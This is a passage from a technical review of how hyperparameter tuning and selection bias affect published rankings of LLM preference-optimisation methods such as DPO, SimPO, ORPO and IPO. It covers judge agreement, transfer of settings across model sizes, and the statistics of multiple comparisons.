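The numbers are correlations with the average over eleven benchmarks. Holding beta fixed helped a lot at 14B, made little difference at 1.7B and made things worse at 0.6B, so beta is only part of the problem. Reward accuracy predicted this average very well at the two smallest sizes but was useless or misleading at the larger ones. These correlations are rough because each beta had only a few learning rates to compare.

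Validation loss looked like a better signal in an earlier set of runs, where an algorithm searched 20 configurations at each size for low validation loss. Its average correlation was 0.67 with the static benchmarks but still only 0.16 with chat. These runs started from differently trained SFT models and covered a much wider range of betas, which may have included some obvious failures that are easier to detect with any signal.

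The main experiment reports normalised regret, not the loss in benchmark points, so a regret of 1 could be harmless if all the configurations scored about the same. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each configuration with only one random seed, so random variation between training runs could have weakened the correlations and changed which configuration came out best.

### Agreement between benchmarks and between judges

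A tuning signal is more useful if similar benchmarks would lead to the same choice. Mahadik and colleagues checked this by correlating the rankings from each pair of benchmarks, then did the same for the two judges' overall chat rankings:

| Qwen3 size | Chat benchmarks with each other | Static benchmarks with each other | Qwen judge with Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
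| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

The static benchmarks test such different abilities that we shouldn't expect the same settings to be best for all of them. A learning rate that helps with maths may do nothing for common sense, or make it worse. The best settings for the static benchmarks as a group also differ from those for chat. At 8B, the best learning rate tested was 4e-7 for chat and ten times higher for the static benchmarks. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar conflict within a single training run, where a reward model's scores rose while translation and reading comprehension got worse.

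The judges' agreement from 1.7B upwards is reassuring for anyone who tunes on an average of several chat benchmarks, but they agreed less on single benchmarks. For MT-Bench, the correlation was 0.52 at 8B and 0.45 at 14B, so a researcher tuning on MT-Bench alone could choose quite different settings with a different judge. The correlation for AlpacaEval 2 was higher, at 0.83 or above from 1.7B upwards. At 0.6B the judges tended to prefer opposite configurations, possibly because the responses were too alike to rank reliably.

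Mahadik and colleagues point out that judges with high agreement may still share a bias. Both could score longer answers higher, for example. The judges also graded the same responses to the same prompts. If a configuration happened to do well on those prompts, both judges could rank it highly, and their agreement would be weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

A result from a different model family shows why a shared bias is a concern. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine common configurations on three Llama models. On Llama 3.1-8B, the other three chat benchmarks correlated strongly with each other (0.92 on average), but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all of them (−0.17 to −0.42). They suggest this may be because AlpacaEval's judge outputs a single token, without written reasoning. But AlpacaEval 2 is also the only one of the four for which they list a length-controlled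 score. If some configurations led to longer answers and the judge gave those answers higher scores, the other three benchmarks could agree because they share a length bias. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

### Settings copied between sizes and datasets

Another option that takes little compute is to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a larger one. For chat, the rankings of the nine common configurations correlated positively between 0.6B and 1.7B (0.70) and among the three larger sizes (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between these two groups was negative (−0.13 to −0.72). So a configuration that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one.

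Copying the configuration from the nearest model size was no safer. On all eleven benchmarks, the best common configuration for 1.7B was almost the worst for 4B, with a regret of 0.997, while the best one for 0.6B had a regret of only 0.29 at 8B. Configuration rankings also didn't always match between similarly sized models from different families. The correlation between Qwen3 and Llama rankings was 0.67 for the smallest pair of models, but −0.67 and −0.40 for the two larger pairs.

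To test whether settings transfer between datasets, Mahadik and colleagues trained the same SFT models on UltraFeedback. The table gives the best learning rate and beta on each dataset, again by the average over all eleven benchmarks:

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret from using Dolci's best on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 |
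| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the configuration that did best of the nine on Dolci did worst on UltraFeedback. This may be partly because training on UltraFeedback was shorter. One pass took about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for Dolci, and a shorter run may need larger steps to get as far. With only two datasets, we can't say how often such reversals happen.

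Every winner in the table is also at the edge of the grid, with the lowest beta on Dolci or the highest learning rate on UltraFeedback, so the best values may lie outside it. The SimPO paper used UltraFeedback for some of its experiments, with the same batch size and a single pass, but its highest learning rate, 1e-6, is the lowest in this common grid. Its DPO baselines might have benefited from a higher rate, but they used Mistral and Llama 3 models, and Qwen3's best settings may not carry over to those.

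### Choosing after part of a run

Partial training runs predicted the final ranking of configurations much better. After 600 steps, about 30% of training on Dolci, the ranking on all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 for the five models, ordered from smallest to largest. At 4B, the configuration that led after 600 steps was also the best at the end.

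A researcher could train twelve configurations for 30% of a run each and finish only the best three, which would use as much computing as 5.7 full runs instead of twelve. The saving would be somewhat smaller in practice because the extra evaluations also use computing time. In the study as a whole, evaluation took 29% of the computing time.

The right time to choose varies, though. After 96 steps on UltraFeedback, the chat ranking for the 1.7B model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but after 144 steps the correlation was 0.72. In the summarisation experiments, models trained with a small beta often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so an early check would have favoured them too much. The timing matters most when researchers compare methods, because a variant that learns quickly may lead after 30% of training and fall behind by the end. Mahadik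 and colleagues tested only DPO, so their correlations may not hold for SimPO or KTO.

Partial runs reduce the compute spent on training but not the selection bias. The early and final scores come from the same prompts, and prompts that happen to favour a model at step 600 may still favour it at step 2,031. This probably explains some of the correlation between the early and final rankings.

Researchers can also save runs by using the results so far to decide what to try next. Mahadik and colleagues simulated four such search algorithms using their logged results. One of the algorithms, CQR, consistently found better configurations than random search when each of two parallel workers had time for eight full runs. When each worker had time for only one, none of the four did detectably better than random search. Two methods with the same tuning budget may therefore not be tuned equally well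 if one is tuned with an adaptive algorithm and the other with random search.

### Choosing a model to use and choosing between methods

Whether tuning on a judge benchmark is reasonable depends on what the researchers want to know. Suppose there are $k$ candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a signal has a correlation of $\rho$ with those true scores. If everything follows a normal distribution, the candidate that the signal picks will on average beat a typical candidate by

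$$\rho\,\tau\,E(k).$$

For ten candidates with a $\tau$ of 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and the noise assumed earlier (a standard error of 1.5 points, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors), the benchmark's correlation with the true scores is about 0.88. For validation loss, we can use the correlation of 0.18 that Mahadik and colleagues found for chat as a rough value.

| Signal | True gain over a typical candidate | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
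|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 score | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Validation loss | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

A developer who wants a good chat model should choose by the benchmark, because the resulting model is about two points better and the 0.8-point overstatement in its reported score matters little to its users. Mahadik and colleagues similarly recommend choosing by several chat benchmarks, checking static benchmarks for drops in score, and, if the judges disagree, asking people to evaluate the models before important decisions.

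Those 0.8 points matter in a paper that claims one method is better than another, because the winning score is no longer an unbiased estimate of how the model would do on new prompts. Equal tuning budgets cancel much of this error, but if one method happens to fit the judge's preferences better, tuning both on that judge may increase that method's advantage.

Choosing by validation loss removes the selection bias but can still make the comparison unfair, because each method has its own loss and one may track answer quality better than another. If the correlation were 0.5 for one method and zero for the other, the first would gain about 1.5 points in this example solely because its loss is more useful. Researchers can avoid this problem by having a judge score both methods on a separate set of prompts, which gives them the same signal for both without using the benchmark they report.

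## Do method rankings survive when every method is tuned?

Researchers can check a published ranking by tuning all the methods themselves on one model and one dataset. Three groups have done this with large searches. None gave every method the same tuning budget, and none describes a separate selection set for its main comparisons, so small gaps between methods should be read as cautiously in their results as in the papers they were checking. Gaps too large to be due to chance are more useful, as are changes in a gap as the tuning improves.

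### A near tie between the best models

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers commonly search for a new method's best settings, then compare it with a baseline at default settings. They instead tuned DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, all on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to two weeks on their cluster of 256 GPUs.

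They trained on preference pairs from SafeRLHF and tested on prompts from HH-RLHF. Both datasets are about helpful and safe answers, but people and models produced them in different ways, so the test prompts differ from the training data, as real users' prompts would. Every method got the same learning rates, from 1e-6 to 2e-5, and either one or three epochs. The rest of the grid depended on the method:

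| Method | Values searched | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Beta: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | Beta: 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 6 |
| SimPO | Beta: 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5; gamma: 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 24 |

Scoring so many models with GPT-4 would have been expensive, so Ahrabian and colleagues used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and counted whichever response it scored higher as the winner. They acknowledge that better reward models have appeared since.

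With each method at its best settings, SimPO beat DPO on 51.12% of the test prompts and lost on 47.51%, with ties on the rest. Excluding ties, SimPO won 51.8% of the time, but it would take about 3,000 prompts for a lead of that size to exceed two standard errors. SimPO's best settings were also chosen from nearly five times as many runs as DPO's. Its responses were 23% shorter than DPO's on average, so longer responses don't explain its lead. Length-normalised DPO and DPO were even closer, at 49.47% to 49.04%.

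The methods differed more at less successful settings. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared each method's 75th-percentile run, which did better than three quarters of that method's runs. In this comparison, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.33% of prompts. Many DPO runs had barely improved on the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend that people who can do only a few runs start with SimPO.

SimPO's larger grid doesn't give it the same advantage here, because a percentile, unlike a maximum, doesn't tend to rise with the number of runs. But a percentile does depend on the range of values tried. DPO's largest beta was 50 times its smallest, while SimPO's was only 2.5 times its smallest, and SimPO's grid covered the values that Meng and colleagues had recommended. In the DPO runs, lower betas generally scored better, so leaving out 0.3 and 0.5 would probably have raised DPO's 75th percentile.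 Part of SimPO's apparent robustness may come from a better starting grid. The result is still useful to someone who plans to copy the recommended settings, but it is weaker evidence that the loss itself is easier to tune.

Ahrabian and colleagues chose their SFT checkpoint by its score on the test set, and they describe no other data for picking the best run of each method. All three methods started from that checkpoint, so choosing it this way raises their scores without obviously favouring one of them. The choice among preference-optimisation runs is more of a concern because SimPO had the larger search at that stage.

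### Giving ORPO a beta

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods, using about 651 GPU-days in total. Their main chat experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, then trained it on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback.

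ORPO needed some changes before they could compare it with the others. It originally trains straight from the base model, without a separate SFT stage, by adding a term that imitates the winning response to a term that compares the two responses. The comparison uses the log-odds of each response:

$$o_\theta(y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y)}{1-p_\theta(y)}, \qquad p_\theta(y) = \exp\big(m_\theta(y)\big).$$

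As before, $m_\theta(y)$ is the average log-probability per token. Gorbatovski and colleagues dropped the imitation term, started from an SFT model and multiplied the log-odds by a beta:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,o_\theta(y_w) - o_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

A beta of 1 gives ORPO's original comparison term. With a smaller beta, the loss flattens at a larger log-odds gap between winner and loser, so training keeps widening the gap on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The same changes were made to ASFT, which also uses log-odds but scores the winner and loser separately.

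They first tested the new training order without the beta, using only UltraFeedback for both stages:

| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, original form from the base model | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| ORPO, comparison term only, from an SFT model | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

ORPO's original form trails DPO by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, while its new form leads by 0.7. A larger search cannot explain the gain, because the original form had 24 possible configurations (three learning rates, four weights for the comparison term, and one or two epochs) and the new form had three. But this is a redesign as much as a tuning result. The results show that the odds-based comparison can work about as well as DPO's, and that the original ORPO recipe did worse on this model even after a search.

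Tuning beta then raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by another 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27 in the main Llama 3.1 8B experiment. On Reddit summarisation, where GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference ones, ORPO gained 7.0 points and ASFT gained 43.4. The main grid already included a beta of 1, so tuning could not lower either score. On AlpacaEval 2, choosing from 24 configurations instead of the four with a beta of 1 would add at most about 1.4 points by luck, so most of ORPO's gain there and nearly all of ASFT's are probably real.

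The gain is also enough to change ORPO's rank. Subtracting it from ORPO's final score of 28.25% leaves 24.79%, below DPO's 26.82%. A paper that tuned DPO's beta but used ORPO without a beta would have ranked DPO first.

### Four methods close together and four behind them

The results at 8 billion parameters were as follows. The number of configurations comes from multiplying the listed betas and learning rates:

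| Method | Configurations | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 24 | 28.25% | 28.59% | 20.9% |
| IPO | 18 | 28.18% | 24.43% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 7 | 27.65% | 25.62% | 21.5% |
| DPO | 18 | 26.82% | 23.69% | 19.0% |
| NCA | 36 | 23.21% | 18.67% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 23.19% | 18.85% | 15.2% |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 23.15% | 19.03% | 17.3% |
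| ASFT | 24 | 20.82% | 16.34% | 13.5% |

The top four methods are pairwise, meaning their losses depend on the difference between the winner's and loser's scores. The bottom four are pointwise, meaning they raise the winner's score and lower the loser's separately.

Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the learning rate for each beta by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which they also report as a result, so their selection set and test set were the same. They also gave the methods unequal tuning budgets. For SimPO, they tried only one learning rate at this size, taken from the SimPO paper, and fixed the ratio of gamma to beta at 0.5. For DPO and IPO, they skipped the lowest learning rate after seeing scores fall as the rate went down.

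The four pairwise methods score within 1.4 points of each other on length-controlled win rate, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so this experiment can't establish an order among them. SimPO might also have ranked higher with a search as large as ORPO's.

The newer version of the paper concludes that, after tuning, all methods "perform similarly or worse than DPO", which understates ORPO's result. ORPO's raw win rate is 4.9 points above DPO's, about 2.7 standard errors even if the two errors are independent. Correcting for length shrinks the gap to 1.4 points, so longer answers probably account for much of it. "Similarly" fairly describes the length-controlled scores, but DPO scores lowest of the four pairwise methods on all three measures.

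The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is much harder to dismiss. The lowest pairwise score is 3.6 points above the highest pointwise score on length-controlled win rate. The pointwise methods had 112 configurations in total and the pairwise methods had 67, so luck from extra trials should have favoured the pointwise methods.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the split between pairwise and pointwise methods by considering all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. Only one puts the four highest scores in the first group, so if the labels were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this result would be 1 in 70, or 0.014. They report this value for every measure at this size. The split also held when they averaged the top three configurations of each method, so it does not depend on a single lucky run.

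They explain the split by what happens when both scores in a pair rise by the same amount. A pairwise loss stays the same, while a pointwise loss changes. Pointwise training can therefore use up model capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down without changing the order of the responses. They think this matters most on tasks of medium difficulty, because a model has more capacity than it needs on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones to improve much with either kind of loss. They support this with small experiments, but call for more work on the mechanism.

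### The same methods on other models and tasks

On Mistral 7B, the pairwise methods again beat all the pointwise ones on every measure, but the order within the pairwise group depended on the benchmark. IPO had the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 24.52% against SimPO's 23.05%. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 22.3% and IPO 15.9%. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either method as the winner by choosing which benchmark to emphasise.

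The gaps mostly disappeared on Llama 3.2 3B, where all eight methods had length-controlled win rates between 10.3% and 11.4%. On the summarisation task, which used the same model, seven of the eight won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons over 500 posts, and ASFT won 87.2%. APO-Zero, a pointwise method, scored highest, but the standard error of about 1.3 points is too large to rank the top seven.

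Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the methods without a judge, by training Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve maths problems. The pairwise methods again matched or beat the pointwise ones, so the difference between them in the chat results is less likely to have come only from using GPT-4 as the judge.

The difference between 3 and 8 billion parameters is a problem for any study of a single model size. According to *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), Spangher and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs. Each algorithm got about 200 runs, far more than most methods got in the experiments above, but all the models were the same size. The 2026 paper compares 20 DPO variants under identical conditions and reports that rankings changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

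The ranking also changed with the amount of supervised training data. Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the best settings from their main experiment on SFT models trained on smaller parts of UltraChat. With 3% of the data, ASFT ranked above ORPO and SimPO, although it had been last with the full dataset. The team did not retune for each SFT model, so we can't tell whether ASFT works better from a weak starting point or its reused settings transferred better.

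Their best DPO settings raise doubts about whether earlier DPO baselines were tuned well enough. The best beta was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below 0.01, the lowest value that Meng and colleagues searched for DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues also went no lower than 0.01. The best value can differ between SFT models, and a beta of 0.01 may have scored nearly as well. Still, trying a lower beta before concluding that a variant beats DPO would take little compute.

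### Which parts of a variant help?

In the RainbowPO study, Zhao and colleagues sorted the differences between DPO and its variants into seven kinds of change, then added them to DPO to see which improved it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs made as in the SimPO paper, with the ArmoRM reward model ranking the sampled answers. They scored every model on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

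The table shows the average effect over raw and length-controlled win rates from both judges, in percentage points:

| Change | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing log-ratios by response length | +1.76 | – |
| Weighting pairs by the reference model's uncertainty | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Choosing training responses by rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Mixing the reference model with a fixed margin | +0.04 | +1.59 |
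| Adding a margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Using IPO's squared loss | −1.21 | – |
| Adding a term that imitates the winner | – | −2.26 |

Zhao and colleagues judged four of the seven useful, presumably the four with positive effects in the middle column. Three of these add less than 0.2 points to plain DPO, while a single raw win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Only length normalisation has a noticeable average effect on its own. RainbowPO combines length normalisation with the mixed reference and the uncertainty weighting, and leaves out rejection sampling because that did worse alongside length normalisation.

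The mixed reference shows how closely some of these methods are related. With alpha between 0 and 1, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta m_\theta - \alpha\,\beta\,\Delta m_{\mathrm{ref}} - (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\big),$$

where $\Delta m_\theta$ is the winner's average log-probability per token minus the loser's, and $\Delta m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. An alpha of 0 gives SimPO and an alpha of 1 gives length-normalised DPO. Zhao and colleagues tuned gamma first with alpha at 0, then tuned alpha, and settled on 0.25. So the two methods that Ahrabian and colleagues found nearly equal at their best are the two ends of one family, and a search over alpha can pick a point in between.

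To keep the search affordable, Zhao and colleagues worked greedily. They added one change at a time, tuned the hyperparameters that mattered most for it, kept the best result and moved on. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the length-controlled win rate rose as follows:

| Step | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, three epochs | 41.88% |
| Add length normalisation | 44.27% |
| Add the mixed reference | 47.45% |
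| Adjust the warm-up | 48.52% |
| Add uncertainty weighting | 51.66% |

The result of a greedy search depends on the order in which changes are tried. Adding the mixed reference to plain DPO lowered this win rate by 1.7 points, so someone who tried it first might have discarded it. Chance gains can also accumulate, because each step starts from the configuration that scored best of several on the same 805 prompts. The paper describes no separate selection set and reports choosing the temperature for rejection sampling by benchmark performance. The test set therefore seems to have guided the search, as in the other two studies.

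One of the steps changes the warm-up, the early part of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, and leaves the loss function alone. Zhao and colleagues changed the warm-up from 10% of training to 150 steps. In the comparison with other methods, they made the same change for plain DPO, with the same beta and learning rate, and its win rate rose from 41.88% to 43.65%. This 1.8-point gain is as large as the average effect of length normalisation and larger than the effect of any other change added to DPO alone.

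SimPO scored 48.40% when it was also trained with the new warm-up, and the mixed reference scored 48.52% with the same beta, gamma, learning rate and warm-up. On this measure, nearly all of RainbowPO's 3.3-point lead over SimPO appeared only with the addition of uncertainty weighting, which SimPO did not get in this comparison. On the other three measures, the mixed reference beat SimPO by 1.3 to 3.5 points.

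The choice of judge also affects which parts of RainbowPO appear to help. Removing the mixed reference from the final method lowered its length-controlled win rate from 51.66% to 50.52% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but raised it from 63.94% to 64.64% with Llama 3 70B. Both changes are small enough to be noise. Removing length normalisation lowered the win rate with both judges, by 6.0 and 6.5 points.

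### SimPO's lead after one epoch and after three

Zhao and colleagues compared DPO and SimPO twice, first after one epoch and then after three, with further adjustments to both methods' hyperparameters. SimPO's lead over DPO, in percentage points, was:

| Measure on AlpacaEval 2 | One epoch | Three epochs, adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo | +10.0 | +4.8 |
| Raw, GPT-4 Turbo | +3.8 | +0.6 |
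| Length-controlled, Llama 3 70B | +6.5 | +0.8 |
| Raw, Llama 3 70B | +0.2 | −1.7 |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks on all four measures, mostly because DPO improves. DPO's length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.95% to 43.65%, while SimPO's rose only from 47.96% to 48.40%. Zhao and colleagues report that SimPO rarely gains from extra epochs, as Meng and colleagues had found. A comparison that gives every method one epoch therefore looks equal but favours SimPO, at least on this model and data.

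DPO still trails SimPO by 4.8 points on the measure most papers report, length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each score has a standard error of under one point. Luck in the hyperparameter search might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. DPO scores higher when Llama 3 70B is the judge and length is not controlled for. DPO's answers were longer, averaging 2,284 in length against SimPO's 1,843, which may explain why the raw and length-controlled results differ.

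The one-epoch comparison also shows how much a new method's lead can shrink against a stronger rival. RainbowPO beat DPO by 10.1 points but SimPO by only 0.1, so it would have looked like a major advance if DPO had been the only baseline.

### DPO, IPO and ORPO in different studies

Tuning has not produced a consistent ranking of DPO and IPO across studies. Zhao and colleagues searched hyperparameters for each method separately and found DPO 2.4 points better on length-controlled win rate, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found IPO 1.4 points ahead on Llama 3.1 8B. Neither gap is large, and the studies used different starting models and preference data.

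ORPO's rank varies much more. It scored slightly higher than DPO in the Llama 3.1 8B experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues. But in the one-epoch comparison by Zhao and colleagues, it scored 22.91% on AlpacaEval 2, 15 points behind DPO and about the same as Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any preference training (22.92%).

The imitation term may explain part of this. Zhao and colleagues found that adding one to length-normalised DPO lowered its length-controlled win rate by 4.4 points, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got much better results from ORPO after removing the term. Two papers can therefore both report tuning ORPO but test rather different losses.

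### Where "collapse" fits

A ranking has collapsed if tuning removes the leads that separated its methods, so that their remaining order could easily be chance. By that standard, the word fits some parts of these results and not others:

| Study | Gaps that shrink | Orders that reverse | Gaps that remain | Does "collapse" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | SimPO and DPO nearly tie at their best settings | None between the best models | SimPO is clearly ahead at the 75th percentile | For the best models, yes; for typical runs, no |
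| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Pairwise methods are within 1.4 points at 8B; all eight are within 1.1 points at 3B | ORPO passes DPO at 8B once it has a tuned beta | Pairwise methods lead pointwise ones by at least 3.6 points at 8B | Among pairwise methods and at 3B, yes; between the two groups at 8B, no |
| Zhao and colleagues | SimPO's lead over DPO falls from 10.0 points to 4.8 | DPO passes SimPO on raw win rate with Llama 3 70B as judge | SimPO leads by 4.8 points on length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 Turbo | No, though the lead roughly halves |

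## What do comparisons that fix one setting for all methods show?

Tuning every method separately can take tens of thousands of GPU-hours, as it did for Ahrabian and colleagues. Training every method with the same learning rate, beta and number of epochs takes less compute. Xiaoyi Li compared 20 losses this way in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a single-author preprint from March 2026 whose experiments took about 235 GPU-hours in total.

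Using the same setting for every method prevents selection bias, because each method is tried only once. Matched tuning instead gives each method the same number of tries, over ranges that suit it. If the shared values are the usual ones for DPO, the comparison shows how well the other losses work at DPO's settings.

### The same beta in different losses

Li used a learning rate of 1e-6 and a beta of 0.1 for all four preference losses whose settings the preprint lists (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO). *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes these values as standard choices for DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, but Li used 0.1, with a gamma of 0.5.

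The effect on SimPO is easy to calculate. Training pushes on each pair with a weight of

$$\sigma\big(\gamma - \beta\,[\,m_\theta(y_w) - m_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),$$

which should shrink as the winner pulls ahead. The table compares Li's values with those Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Base:

| Winner's lead per token | Weight at beta 2.0, gamma 1.0 | Weight at beta 0.1, gamma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
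| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

With Li's values, training pushes almost as hard on pairs the model already orders correctly as on pairs it can't tell apart. The winner reaches the target margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the loser's, which makes its tokens on average about 150 times as probable. The tuning tips in the SimPO code repository suggest a gamma of 0.25 to 0.4 times beta, while Li's is five times beta. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the trained model moves, so continuing to push this hard could do a lot of damage.

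Beta affects the size of the updates too. If $\Delta$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

Under plain gradient descent, halving beta therefore halves the first step, just as halving the learning rate would. According to an approximate rule derived in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), runs with the same product of learning rate and beta end up on similar paths in $\beta\Delta$. Li used an optimiser from the Adam family, which rescales each update. This cancels much of a constant factor like beta's, but it doesn't remove the difference in how quickly the push fades.

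A single bad hyperparameter value can make a good method look harmful. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* tested five values of one hyperparameter in ML-RDPO, a DPO variant that also uses ratings of the responses. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 2.43% at the worst value and 23.45% at the best, while the SFT model scored 15.11%. The best values differed for another model family.

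*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a search much closer to matched tuning. At a single learning rate, the researchers tried seven betas for DPO and twelve combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO. They then tried four more learning rates with each method's best two settings, for a total of 15 DPO runs and 20 SimPO runs over different ranges. Their own method keeps DPO's loss but changes the reference model, and even that change generally required a larger beta.

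### Twenty losses on school maths

Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on preference pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. The model, data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule were the same for every loss. Each loss got five runs with different seeds, and Li scored the models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Eleven of the 19 alternatives scored higher than DPO on average and eight scored lower. These are some of the results:

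| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.75% | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
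| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Li concludes that changing the loss gives negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

SimPO's last place is weak evidence against it, because it probably ran with a beta of 0.1. Li writes that all the variants ran at their "published default hyperparameters", but 0.1 is not SimPO's published default. The appendix makes no exception to its listed settings for the 20-loss experiment, and SimPO scored nearly the same there as in a separate set of runs at those settings (38.67%). AlphaPO, which came second to last, generalises SimPO and may have had the same problem. For most of the other losses, including ORPO, Li doesn't list the method-specific values.

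Other signs also suggest that the settings didn't suit every loss. Li reports that training went badly wrong with SPPO, Cal-DPO and BetaDPO, although the first two still scored above DPO. The runs were also short. If each micro-batch contained one prompt, as the stated batch size implies, a run made only about 150 updates, which would favour losses that learn quickly at this learning rate.

Li acknowledges that tuning each variant could change the scores but thinks it unlikely to change the conclusion. This is hard to assume, because tuning beta changed ASFT's AlpacaEval 2 score by 8 points in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

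It is also not always clear which method a row represents. The preprint describes ODPO as online DPO and RDPO as DPO with a robust divergence penalty, but in the documentation for oxRL, Li's training software, ODPO adds an offset to the preference margin and R-DPO penalises length.

### Nineteen comparisons with DPO

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Researchers often call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which allows a false alarm in an average of one in 20 comparisons between equally good methods. Over 19 such comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 62% if the tests were independent.

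The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. With 19 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0026, and only SimPO's difference passes. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is below the usual threshold but five times the corrected one. SimPO's would also be the only significant difference under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict method that controls the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

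The correction is appropriate for someone who picks the best of 19 results, but it makes real gains much harder to detect, especially with five seeds. If both methods have DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, a true gain of 4 points would pass the corrected threshold only about 20% of the time. The gain would have to be nearly 8 points to pass 80% of the time. Li states that the experiment has 80% power to detect gains of 1 point, but with this much variation a gain that small would pass about 1% of the time.

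Several variants could therefore be usefully better than DPO, even though none beat it significantly. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's gain over DPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Four of the 19 differences have p-values below 0.05, two in each direction, while chance alone would produce about one. The data don't establish that ORPO is better, nor do they support Li's estimate that the loss function accounts for only about one point.

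If ORPO's lead is real, it may come from the loss term that trains the model to imitate the winning response. Plain supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions scored 54.36%, slightly more than ORPO, so imitation alone works well on this task.

### Seeds that did not change the training order

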